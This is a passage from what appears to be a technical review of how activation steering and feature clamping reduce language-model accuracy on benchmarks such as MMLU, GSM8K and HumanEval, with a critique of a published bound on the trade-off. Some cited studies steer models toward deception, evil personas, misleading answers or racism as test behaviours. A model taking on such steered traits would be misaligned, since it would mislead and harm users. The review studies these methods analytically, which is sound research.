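Durmus repeated the sweep on PubMedQA, whose questions about medical research are answered yes, no or maybe. Most of the 29 features again had a usable range of −5 to 5. Guessing is much easier to distinguish from a constant answer on PubMedQA than on MMLU. Always answering "yes" would score 55.2% on PubMedQA's expert-labelled questions and uniform guessing would score about 33%, whereas on MMLU both strategies score about 25%. Durmus plots the PubMedQA curves but doesn't state the accuracy they fall to, which is the number needed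 to distinguish the two.

Exact figures are available for a smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make it refuse more unsafe requests. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They tested candidates from this group on 250 other prompts and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

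They clamped the feature, setting its activation to a chosen value at every token, instead of adding a fixed vector. Clamping it to 12 adds 12 times its direction where the feature is inactive, but only 7 times where its activation is already 5. Clamping is therefore close to ordinary steering on text unrelated to refusal, as long as the feature is mostly inactive there.

Phi-3 Mini scored 68.8% on MMLU without steering, 58.6% with the feature clamped to 10, and 36.0% with it clamped to 12. Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 more than tripled the loss, from 10.2 to 32.8 points. If the loss had grown with the square of the clamp value, it would have reached only 14.7 points. At 12, accuracy was still 11 points above the 25% expected by chance, about a quarter of the original lead.

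O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the model refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the fall. The choice of layer may have contributed, because they steered after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers, where their autoencoder trained best, and most of the network could then amplify the disturbance. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell, from 65.0% to 60.1% at a clamp value of 10 and to 53.8% at 12. The loss at 12 was about a third of the loss on MMLU at the same value.

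For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues made some attention heads attend more strongly to a safety instruction in the prompt, without adding a vector. This lowered MMLU accuracy to 56.3%, slightly below the result with the feature clamped to 10. The safety instruction alone lowered accuracy by less than a point. Methods other than steering vectors can therefore also damage unrelated abilities, although this experiment doesn't show whether the two methods do so in the same way.

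### Small losses at working strengths

The accuracy lost at moderate steering strengths matters more in practice, because nobody would deploy a model at a coefficient that makes it useless. Wolf and colleagues scored behaviour from −1 to 1, as the probability of an aligned response minus that of a misaligned one. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the average score for every behaviour they tested. They describe the loss of MMLU accuracy at that coefficient as "not too great".

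Anthropic also changed the model's behaviour substantially at steering strengths where MMLU accuracy held up. Moving the factor for a "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. The same change to a "political neutrality" feature raised that share from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpret as neutrality on the issue. A model broken by steering could also reach 50% by choosing between the two answers at random, so this score alone can't distinguish neutrality from damage. Random choice is unlikely here because MMLU accuracy changed little over the same range.

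The most detailed figures for moderate steering come from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They tested six models with vectors for three behaviours: preferring immediate rewards, opposing LGBTQ rights, and showing awareness of being a language model. They added each vector at a single layer with coefficients of −1.5 and 1.5, giving six steered scores per model. The vectors are unnormalised differences of means, so a coefficient of 1.5 adds one and a half times the average difference in activations between the contrasting examples.

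| Model | MMLU without steering | Lowest steered score | Highest steered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 59.6% | 51.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that performance is "virtually unchanged", with changes typically below 5 points. This fairly describes the 3B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen, which lost at most 3.2 points. But Llama 2 7B lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six settings, and the largest loss is about a quarter of its margin above chance.

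The largest change in the table is Qwen 7B's gain of 12.3 points, from 46.1% to 58.4%, when steered away from self-awareness. It also improved in four of the other five settings. A steering vector for self-awareness contains no facts about law or medicine, so the model probably already knew many of these answers. Without steering, it scored 20 points below Qwen 3B, a smaller model from the same family, which suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge lowered its score. The model may have been giving its answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise, and steering may have changed that form.

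Gemma 7B scored 22.0% in every setting, with or without steering. Google reported 64.3% for this model before its chat training, so a score below chance is surprising. It is more surprising still that the score didn't change by even a tenth of a point. The model may have given the same letter every time, or the scoring may have failed to read most of its answers. In either case, the test could hardly have detected a loss in accuracy, so the unchanged score isn't evidence that steering is harmless.

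The same researchers also tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. Llama 2 7B lost up to 3.7 points and Gemma 7B up to 1.1. Each of the four Qwen models had the same score in all six steered settings as without steering: 37.5%, 18.0%, 62.8% and 64.2%, from the smallest model to the largest. The vectors moved Qwen 7B's MMLU score by as much as 12 points, so one would expect them to change at least a few TriviaQA answers. The steering may never have taken effect during that test, so the Qwen results are weak evidence that steering leaves factual recall intact.

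Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stickland and colleagues, in which strong steering sometimes reduced a model's performance about as much as halving its pretraining compute would. A loss of that size could look small on MMLU but still be expensive to make up by training a better model.

### Models with no accuracy to lose

In *Deep Noir*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) steered three models of about one billion parameters each (Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 1B and Gemma 3 1B) to make them better at recognising spam or at judging whether a text is positive or negative. They checked for side effects on 200 MMLU questions from four subjects. The unsteered models scored between 22% and 29%, already close to the 25% expected by chance, so the test could show little or no fall to chance under steering.

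With the spam vectors, Llama's score fell by 9.5 points, OLMo's rose by 8.5, and Gemma's fell by 2.5. The sentiment vectors changed every score by 4 points or less. Bobe and colleagues call the changes noisy because the baselines are so close to chance, but they still conclude that sentiment steering has little effect on MMLU scores, while spam steering affects them in some models.

If a model guesses on 200 questions, the standard error of its accuracy is 3.1 points. If it guesses independently before and after steering, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, or 4.3 points. OLMo's gain and Llama's loss are therefore each about two standard errors. One difference this large among six comparisons would not be surprising, but pure guessing would usually produce fewer than two.

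Letter preferences could explain these changes in accuracy without any change in knowledge. Suppose a model mostly answers B, which is right on 29% of the 200 questions. If steering makes it switch to D, which is right on 20%, its score falls by up to 9 points. The reverse switch would raise its score by the same amount. Llama's result looks especially like this kind of effect. It started at no more than 29%, so it must have ended at 19.5% or lower, and a model can't fall below chance just by losing knowledge. Either its letter choices matched the answer key badly, or some of its answers were unusable, or it was unlucky with these 200 questions.

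The spam vector also lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by 10 points, which Bobe and colleagues regard as comparable to Llama's loss. The two drops are similar in size but may mean different things. Mistral's developers reported about 60% on the full MMLU for the original model, which is well above chance, so a 10-point drop from there would be a real loss. Mistral's unsteered score on the same 200 questions would make the comparison much clearer.

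Harder tests make this problem worse for the small open models that researchers usually steer. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, and models with seven or eight billion parameters often score only in the 30s on it. Its most widely used subset has 198 questions, so the standard error for random guessing is again 3.1 points. A model that starts at 33% is less than three standard errors above chance before any steering, so even a decline all the way to chance would be hard to distinguish from noise. Stronger models score further above chance on GPQA, so they would be better for testing whether difficult reasoning fails at lower coefficients than factual recall.

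### Steering vectors against random vectors

In these sweeps, accuracy falls when researchers add a large vector that represents harmfulness, racism or refusal, but the sweeps don't show whether the fall depends on what the vector represents. Any vector that large might reduce accuracy as much, because it makes the residual stream unlike what the later layers normally receive.

The natural control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layers and token positions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A random vector of length 64 therefore moves the stream by only about 1 along a given direction, such as the one that separates answer A from answer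 B. If it lowered accuracy as much as a steering vector of length 64, most of the drop would be due to length. The steering vector's direction would also matter if it lowered accuracy much more than the random vector did, perhaps because it interferes with features that the model uses to answer questions.

Steering at several layers makes it harder to compare steering vectors fairly with random ones. Wolf and colleagues add their racism vectors at 20 layers. If these vectors each have length 1 and point in roughly the same direction, their sum has a length of nearly 20. The sum of 20 independent random vectors of the same length has a length of only about √20, or 4.5. A control that used a new random vector at each layer would therefore match the length at every layer but add less than a quarter of the total, making the steering vectors look more harmful than they are. Using the same random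 vector at all 20 layers avoids this. The experiment also needs to be repeated with several random vectors, since a single one might be unusually harmful or harmless.

None of the three wide MMLU sweeps reports such a comparison. Bobe and colleagues compared their method with 30 random configurations, but these varied only the layer, the attention heads and the strength, not the steering direction. The comparison therefore tests how well the method chooses where and how strongly to steer, but not whether another direction would have had the same effect on MMLU accuracy.

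The closest evidence is Cox and colleagues' control with random directions, described earlier. It suggests that a large enough vector can make the model's answer stop depending on the question, even if the vector represents nothing in particular. It doesn't show whether steering vectors do this at a smaller length than random ones.

The usable steering range on MMLU was about the same for all 29 of Anthropic's features, though the list in Durmus's appendix includes topics as different as ageism, racism, empathy, American history and Asian food. This is some indirect evidence that the damage depends mainly on the size of the added vector, rather than on each topic interfering with the questions in its own way. But the model uses all of these directions to represent something, so they may share properties that random directions lack.

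A proper control would repeat the MMLU experiments with ten random vectors on the models that Wolf and colleagues used. This would take a few days at most, since their complete set of experiments took at most four hours on two mid-range graphics processors. Recording the probabilities of the four answer letters for every question in the same runs would also show whether random vectors and steering vectors bring a model's accuracy to 25% in the same way.

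## What happens when the model must write out its answer

Choosing a letter takes one token, but people mostly use language models for tasks that take hundreds, such as explaining something, writing code or holding a conversation. Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability that the model answers an unrelated query correctly, and in their main experiments they estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. This estimate is too high if steering damages long answers at smaller vector sizes than it damages letter choices.

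Steering is likely to damage a long written answer more often than a one-letter answer, because each token is another chance for an error. Suppose that under steering each token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer. A one-letter answer would then escape damage 99% of the time, but a 300-token answer only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Real models sometimes recover from a bad token, so this exaggerates the difference. But errors can also build on each other, because each new token depends on the earlier text and, through attention, on the steered activations from earlier positions.

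### How much steering reaches the answer

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, planned to use MMLU to measure how much steering harms the capabilities of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They added the vector at one middle layer and only at the last token position. MMLU accuracy stayed flat across their whole range of coefficients. When a test takes the answer letter from a single pass, this method steers only one position. When they steered every position instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%.

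They therefore replaced MMLU with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model writes up to 512 tokens of working and ends with a number. Guessing a number scores about zero, compared with 25% for guessing on MMLU, so a broken model's score can fall below 25%.

Models that wrote out their reasoning lost fairly little accuracy at moderate steering strengths. Bhandari and Wade steered the sentiment of three models, in most runs to half of the maximum effect. The uncompressed models lost 2 to 5 points on GSM8K. The procedure favours small losses because it moved to a weaker setting whenever the loss reached 10 points.

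*ChainSearch* (2026) varied how often the vector acts during one chain of reasoning. Steering before every arithmetic step changed more answers than steering once before the first step, but most of the extra changes were for the worse. The effects of repeated steering don't always accumulate. *VERS* (2026) adds a doubt-reducing vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. The vector removed at least 99% of the detected doubt at every point up to the 50th paragraph, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. *VERS* steers at only a few dozen tokens per answer, and it cites earlier work in which steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

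### Reasoning through MMLU with Auto Steer

Sprejer and colleagues had models reason in writing before answering MMLU questions, so each response had text to judge as well as an answer letter to score. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The tool takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets a few of those features to new values.

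The 14 requests included being concise, empathetic or misleading, and the 171 questions consisted of three from each MMLU subject. The researchers compared using Auto Steer alone with putting the request in the prompt, doing both, and doing neither, which gave 9,576 responses per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each response for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour, with 5 as the top score.

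| Model and method | Accuracy | Coherence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, neither | 64.1% | 4.57 | 2.78 |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 66.2% | 4.62 | 2.98 |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| Llama 8B, both | 52.9% | 2.52 | 3.86 |
| Llama 70B, neither | 85.5% | 4.95 | 3.09 |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 86.9% | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 | 3.57 |
| Llama 70B, both | 79.0% | 4.41 | 3.33 |

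Accuracy was lower with Auto Steer than with prompting, by 20 points on the 8B model and 13.5 points on the 70B model. Prompting didn't reduce accuracy, but it also had little effect on the behaviour. It raised the 70B model's behaviour rating by only 0.02, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if prompting changed the behaviour as much as steering did. On the 8B model, using both methods produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone, with higher accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore can't depend only on how strongly the model shows the behaviour.

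The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. On the 8B model, accuracy stayed near 61% with steering toward "concise", "diplomatic" or "persuasive", but fell to 33.3% with "emotional", 32.2% with "humorous" and 24.7% with "educational". The 70B model still scored 62.0% with "educational", but only 36.3% with "motivational". Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength, so these results don't show at what strength accuracy begins to fall.

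### Is 24.7% guessing?

Pure guessing is an unlikely explanation for the 24.7% score, even though the score is within one standard error of chance (3.3 points for 171 questions), because the researchers counted responses without a valid answer tag as wrong. A guesser gets about a quarter of its tagged answers right, so its expected score is close to 24.7% only if nearly every response has a tag. If 40% of the responses lacked one, guessing on the rest would give an expected score of 15%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and the actual score would be more than three standard errors higher.

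Many tags were probably missing, because the "educational" responses had an average coherence of 1.7, and Sprejer and colleagues report that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherence. If so, the model did better than chance when it gave an answer.

The paper doesn't report how many responses lacked a tag, so it can't settle the matter. The researchers labelled these responses "no answer" and released their results, so someone could probably count them. Steering doesn't necessarily cause missing answers. *SteeringSafety* (2025) counted them separately on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and found only 34 invalid answers among 12,500 from Llama 3.1 8B in its standard experiments.

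Across individual responses, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.30 in both of Sprejer and colleagues' models, so coherence accounts for about 9% of the variance in whether an answer is right. The researchers conclude that steering strong enough to make the text incoherent also destroys the model's factual reasoning, but the correlation is weak support for this. Some of the correlation comes from the scoring rule, since responses without a tag tend to be incoherent and always count as wrong. Hard questions could also make a response both less coherent and less accurate, with or without steering.

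The least coherent responses, those with coherence near 1, were right 30 to 35% of the time, although any missing tags counted as errors. Guessing would give at most about 25%, so the model kept some ability to pick the right letter even when its responses were close to unreadable.

### Code, traits and summaries

Wolf and colleagues had already tested longer answers in 2024. They applied their harmfulness and racism vectors to Llama 2 13B chat while it worked on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems graded by running the model's code against automated tests. Performance peaked near a coefficient of zero and fell roughly parabolically on both sides, though not symmetrically.

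A preference for one letter can't produce this result, so the loss on MMLU is not just a quirk of multiple choice. But the curve is hard to read precisely. Meta reported 18.3%, or about 30 solved problems, for the version of this model without chat training. A score that low has little room to fall, and its standard error is 3 points. Random code almost never passes the tests, so very strong steering should bring the score to about zero.

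Strong steering eventually weakens even the behaviour it is meant to strengthen. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deception, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the responses for how strongly they showed the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The behaviour ratings rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, though a few formatting behaviours benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

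*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when the model only had to choose between two answers. The share of answers that matched the steered behaviour increased at coefficients between 0 and 2 on Llama 3 8B, and between 0 and 6 on the 70B version, but decreased outside those ranges. At coefficients above 10 or below −10, the models wrote gibberish. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, the behaviour score approaches its maximum as the coefficient grows. The theory classes every response as aligned or misaligned and has no category for gibberish.

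Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the summaries of thirteen models with coefficients from −5 to 5. Beyond 2 in either direction, the models first made up facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the source. A coherence rating could miss this kind of damage. With even stronger steering, the models repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models withstood stronger steering.

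Almost no steering strength made Llama 8B's summaries toxic without substantially reducing their quality. The summaries became toxic only at coefficients of 2 and above, but their quality had already dropped at coefficients above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to toxicity steering to safety training.

### Where the text stops working

Bhandari and Wade also steered how long models reason. Pushing for longer answers eventually made the models write until they hit the 2,048-token limit. When pushed for shorter answers, the models first cut their length by 12 to 30% and then suddenly returned empty ones. On a written multiple-choice test, both failures would appear as missing answers.

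The table gives the range of coefficients at which few responses failed. The vectors have length 1, so the relative norm is the coefficient divided by the length of the residual stream.

| Model | Length of the stream | Range with few failures | Relative norm at the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 0.64 and 0.85 |
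| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 0.38 |

The largest safe coefficient differs by a factor of 50 between Mistral and Gemma, but the relative norms differ by less than a factor of six. Mistral's residual stream has a much smaller norm than Qwen's, which supports the earlier guess about why Mistral broke at much smaller coefficients in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. The stream's norm doesn't fully explain the differences between models, since Qwen has the smallest relative norm in the table. The ranges are approximate because each run used only about ten prompts per coefficient.

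Many papers track damage to text with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model used to score it.

One test measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary text. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a method that blends activations with predicted ones instead of adding a fixed vector. Perplexity rose by at most 5% at the blending strengths that worked best, about 0.4 to 0.6, and by more than 10% at strengths of 0.8 and above. Hao and colleagues had steered models predict the unsteered model's answers, and perplexity worsened on almost all topics even at a coefficient of 1.

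The other method has an unsteered model predict the steered text, which can hide a collapse. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) points out that repetitive text can have low perplexity. If a steered model writes "E E E E", another E is nearly certain to come next, so perplexity approaches 1, the best possible value, even though the text is useless.

### Which breaks first

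The clearest evidence that steering makes a model's text incoherent before it lowers multiple-choice accuracy comes from Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026). *Steering at the Source* steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "hallucination". For every persona except "hallucination", MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the models' text was already incoherent. An instruction-following test also failed to detect the early stages of the text's collapse.

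However, Izawa and colleagues steer only the tokens of the response, so a single-letter answer again has at most one steered position, while a long response has hundreds. The stable MMLU score may therefore reflect where the vector acts more than how robust the model's knowledge is. The fall from 80% to 36% that Bhandari and Wade report suggests that the MMLU score would have dropped much more if Izawa and colleagues had steered the questions too.

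In other experiments, the letter score was the more sensitive measure. One of Herbster and colleagues' methods steers according to which side of a decision boundary a token's activation lies on. In Llama 3.3 70B, neutral tokens lie on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, so the method steers harmless questions too strongly. The model's MMLU score fell 16 points, a sharper drop than on either of two tests of open-ended answers, although the three tests use different scales.

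Hao and colleagues also found that the 70B model's text stayed coherent under stronger steering than the 8B model's, but steering hurt its MMLU score more. With vectors from 89 pairs of examples and a coefficient of 2, the 8B model's score rose by 3.7% and the 70B model's fell by 8.4%. With vectors from one pair, the 8B model's score fell by 31% and the 70B model's by 60%.

One pair may have done so much damage because its vector carried the kind of letter preference described earlier. The two examples in a pair differ only in ending with "(A)" or "(B)", and a vector built from a single pair keeps all of that difference. Averaging many pairs cancels it if the desired answer is A about as often as B. Hao and colleagues give a more general explanation, that averaging removes noise and unrelated features.

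On balance, when the vector acts mainly on the tokens the model writes, text fluency breaks down before letter accuracy does. In that set-up, MMLU is a poor proxy for helpfulness in conversation or long reasoning, and a flat accuracy curve is almost no evidence that the model remains usable. It is still unknown which fails first when the vector also acts on every token of the question. Finding out would require measuring text quality and letter accuracy at the same coefficients and positions.

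The scoring rule can widen the gap, because rescaling the probabilities to the four answer letters hides unusable output. A study that scores only those letters can record no damage even if the model would almost never write one of them.

Steering can also lower a multiple-choice score while barely affecting written answers, when it changes the letters' logits without disturbing ordinary words. For example, if it adds 2 to the logit of B, the model switches to B on every question where the right letter led B by less than 2. The same change would have practically no effect on an essay, where a lone "B" is almost never a plausible next token.

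## Why the first losses are small

In most of the measured curves, accuracy barely moves at small coefficients, then falls faster and faster as the coefficient grows. Wolf and colleagues explain this with two theorems. They conclude that the steered behaviour grows in proportion to the steering norm, while the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of the norm. Doubling the coefficient would then double the gain and quadruple the loss. If a coefficient of 1 lowered accuracy by 1 point, a coefficient of 5 would lower it by 25.

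This describes average accuracy fairly well at small coefficients, but the theorem about helpfulness doesn't prove it. A short direct calculation supports it better and shows when the description fails.

### The two theorems

Both theorems concern a model that answers a query with a single token. Write r for the steering coefficient. The first theorem sets a minimum for the behaviour score B, which is the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one:

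B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + artanh B₀)

- B₀ is the score without steering.
- λ is the distance that one unit of coefficient moves the model's final-layer vector.
- Δ is the margin. For each unit of that distance, steering raises the logit of every aligned answer by at least Δ more than the logit of any misaligned answer.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly a straight line around zero, and artanh is its inverse.

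If B₀ is −0.5 and Δλ is 1, the guaranteed score reaches 0 at a coefficient of 0.55 and reaches 0.9 at about 2. However, the proof gives Δλ/2 where the theorem has Δλ. With Δλ/2, the guaranteed score rises half as fast and reaches 0 at a coefficient of 1.1.

The second theorem sets a maximum for helpfulness P, the probability of the right answer:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε) · (1 + (λσβ)²r²/2)]

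- P₀ is the probability of the right answer without steering.
- 1 − ε is the combined probability of the T most likely tokens, the only ones the theorem considers. Ten tokens typically hold about 90%.
- σ is the standard deviation of the logit shifts that steering causes among those tokens, per unit of distance moved.
- β converts that standard deviation into an average size of shift.
- α measures how evenly the wrong answers' probability is split between those that gain on the right answer and those that lose ground to it. It is at most 0.5.

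The theorem holds with probability 1 − 2/T. Its maximum falls with r² near zero and shrinks in proportion to 1/r² at large coefficients.

### Deriving the second bound

Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, a probability of 60%, and gives B 20%, C 10% and D 10%. Steering adds something to each logit. Only differences between logits matter, so let dᵢ be the shift in wrong answer i's logit minus the shift in A's. The softmax then gives

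P = P₀ / (P₀ + Σ pᵢ e^dᵢ),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers and pᵢ is their unsteered probability. If B gains 1 on A while C and D each lose 1, the sum is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.2 × 0.37, or 0.62, and A's probability falls to 49%.

Wolf and colleagues assume that the final-layer vector moves a distance λr and that its direction is random with respect to the answers. Each dᵢ is therefore λr times the difference between two random numbers with standard deviation σ. They then simplify the sum in four steps, each of which can only lower the sum and raise the maximum for P.

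1. They drop every token outside the top T.
2. They sort the remaining wrong answers into those that gain on the right answer and those that lose ground to it. Within each group, they replace the separate shifts with their average, weighted by probability. Jensen's inequality allows this because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Shifts of 0 and 2, for example, give an average exponential of 4.2, while their average shift of 1 gives only 2.7.
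3. They replace the total probability of each group with that of the smaller group. In the example, both groups have 20%.
4. If the average gain is x and the average loss is y, the remaining sum contains eˣ + e⁻ʸ. They replace this with 1 + m²/2, where m is the smaller of x and y.

Writing the smaller group's probability as (1 − P₀)α(1 − ε) and m as λσβr gives the theorem. In the example, step 4 replaces 3.09 with 1.5, so the upper bound on P is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5), or 67%. The true value is 49%, so the bound is correct, but it doesn't show that P fell because it is above the starting value of 60%.

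The square also comes from step 4. For small shifts, eˣ + e⁻ʸ is approximately 2 + (x − y) + (x² + y²)/2. The term x − y is proportional to the coefficient and disappears only if the average gain and the average loss are equal. The proof discards this term and keeps only a quadratic one, so the theorem has a quadratic form even though the probability itself may have a linear part.

### What the bound rules out

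The table shows the theorem's results for questions with P₀ = 60% and λσβ = 0.5. The first column of results uses α(1 − ε) = 0.45, which is close to the best possible case. The second uses 0.25, for a question on which the wrong answers split unevenly.

| Coefficient | Maximum with α(1 − ε) = 0.45 | Maximum with α(1 − ε) = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 69% | 80% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
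| 10 | 20% | 31% |

In the better case, the maximum stays above the unsteered accuracy of 60% until the coefficient reaches about 3.1, so the theorem doesn't prove that accuracy falls before then. In the other case, the threshold is about 4.9.

These thresholds don't depend on P₀. Because α can't exceed 0.5, the theorem proves a loss only when λσβr exceeds √2, or about 1.41. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of every behaviour score that Wolf and colleagues measured. For the theorem to prove a loss at that coefficient, λσβ would have to be above 0.57, and most of their estimates are lower.

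A more basic problem is that the theorem gives only an upper bound on accuracy. It shows that steering does at least a certain amount of damage, but the claim that weak steering is nearly harmless requires a limit on how much damage it can do. The theorem would still hold if a coefficient of 0.1 cut a model's accuracy from 60% to 30%.

With four options, the theorem also covers only half of the questions, since 1 − 2/4 is one half. The proof requires at least one wrong answer with a larger shift than the right answer and one with a smaller shift. If the shifts are random, the right answer gets the largest of the four on a quarter of the questions, and steering makes the model more likely to be right. On another quarter, it gets the smallest, and every wrong answer becomes more likely relative to it. Wolf and colleagues cover these cases with a separate bound on the average over all questions.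 With the same constants as in the better case above, that bound starts at 83% and stays at or above 60% until the coefficient reaches about 3.4.

Their extension to longer answers is even weaker. For an answer of N tokens, it holds with probability at least 1 − 2N/T, so if T is 10, it guarantees nothing for answers of five tokens or more. They also offer a looser alternative, which relies on a whole answer being no more probable than any one of its tokens.

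### Does the final layer move in proportion to the coefficient?

The logit measurements on Llama 2 13B described earlier support this premise at small coefficients. The distance of 40 to 60 per unit that Wolf and colleagues found is spread over Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a typical token's logit moves by only about 0.2 to 0.3 per unit.

It is reasonable to assume that the final layer moves in proportion to the coefficient when the coefficient is small, since nearly any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough distance. The assumption can't hold as the coefficient keeps growing, because the model normalises the residual stream before computing the logits. If the final layer instead moved in proportion to the square of the coefficient, the quadratic term in the theorem would become a fourth power.

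### Are the logit shifts random?

The second premise is that steering toward racism, for example, does not tend to favour right answers over wrong ones on an unrelated question. Wolf and colleagues tested this by taking the ten most likely tokens on each MMLU question and measuring how far steering shifted each token's logit relative to the right answer's. Pooled over many questions, the shifts roughly followed a bell curve. Their standard deviation grew linearly with the coefficient, by 0.5 per unit for the chat model. For the original model, it grew by 0.2 per unit with the vectors against racism and 0.1 with those against harmfulness.

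This is good evidence about the size of the shifts but weaker evidence that they are random. Suppose steering always raises the logit of B and does nothing else. When B is wrong, its logit rises relative to the right answer's, and when B is right, every wrong answer's logit falls relative to B's. If each letter is right equally often, the pooled shifts are symmetric and average zero, just as random shifts would be. A pooled histogram therefore can't easily show whether stronger steering would lead the model to guess confidently or to give the same answer every time. Separate histograms for questions whose right answer is A, B, C or D would help.

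Wolf and colleagues multiply these standard deviations by 0.8, the average size of a bell-curve variable with a standard deviation of 1, to get a λσβ of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. They also estimate λσβ by fitting the theorem's curve to the measured MMLU accuracy, which gives 0.33 to 0.66. They consider the two ranges consistent, but the loss depends on the square of λσβ, which runs from 0.01 to 0.16 for the measured values and from 0.11 to 0.44 for the fitted ones.

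Some gap in this direction is expected, because true accuracy lies below a loose upper bound and a curve of the same form must bend more sharply to match the data. The good fit isn't strong support for the theory, since nearly every smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its peak. The peak's location near a coefficient of zero is more informative, because a vector that systematically helped or hurt accuracy would have moved the peak to one side.

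### A direct calculation

The average effect of small random shifts can be calculated without any bounds. Suppose steering adds an independent random shift to each option's logit, with mean zero and standard deviation sr, where s is the standard deviation per unit of coefficient. Let p_c be the unsteered probability of the right answer. To second order, a shift x changes p_c as follows:

- If x is added to the right answer's logit, p_c changes by p_c(1 − p_c)x + ½p_c(1 − p_c)(1 − 2p_c)x².
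- If x is added to the logit of wrong answer i, p_c changes by −p_c pᵢ x − ½p_c pᵢ(1 − 2pᵢ)x².

Positive and negative shifts are equally likely, so the terms in x average to zero. The products of two different shifts also average to zero, because the shifts are independent. The average of x² is s²r². Adding the remaining terms over all the options gives

average change in p_c ≈ p_c(Σpᵢ² − p_c)s²r²,

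where the sum now includes the right answer.

| Unsteered probabilities, right answer first | Average change in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | −0.126 s²r² |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | −0.024 s²r² |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 10%, 70%, 10%, 10% | +0.042 s²r² |

Random shifts lower the right answer's probability when the model favours that answer and raise it when the model strongly favours a wrong one, so the effect on a whole test depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 70% and each of the other three 10% on every question. If its top option is right on three-quarters of the questions, its helpfulness averages 55% and falls by 0.084 s²r². If its top option is right on only a quarter of them, its helpfulness averages 25% and doesn't change. In this example, the initial loss is exactly proportional to how far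 the model's average helpfulness exceeds the 25% expected by chance.

The measurements by Wolf and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of these losses. For the strongest noise they measured, the difference between two shifts had a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shifts are independent, that is √2 times the standard deviation of one shift, so s is about 0.35. For a question in the first row of the table, the average loss would then be 1.6 points at a coefficient of 1 and 6.3 points at 2. With the weakest noise, the loss would be about a quarter of a point at 2. The approximation becomes unreliable once typical shifts approach 1, which happens at a coefficient of nearly 3 for the strongest noise.

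### Where losses can be linear

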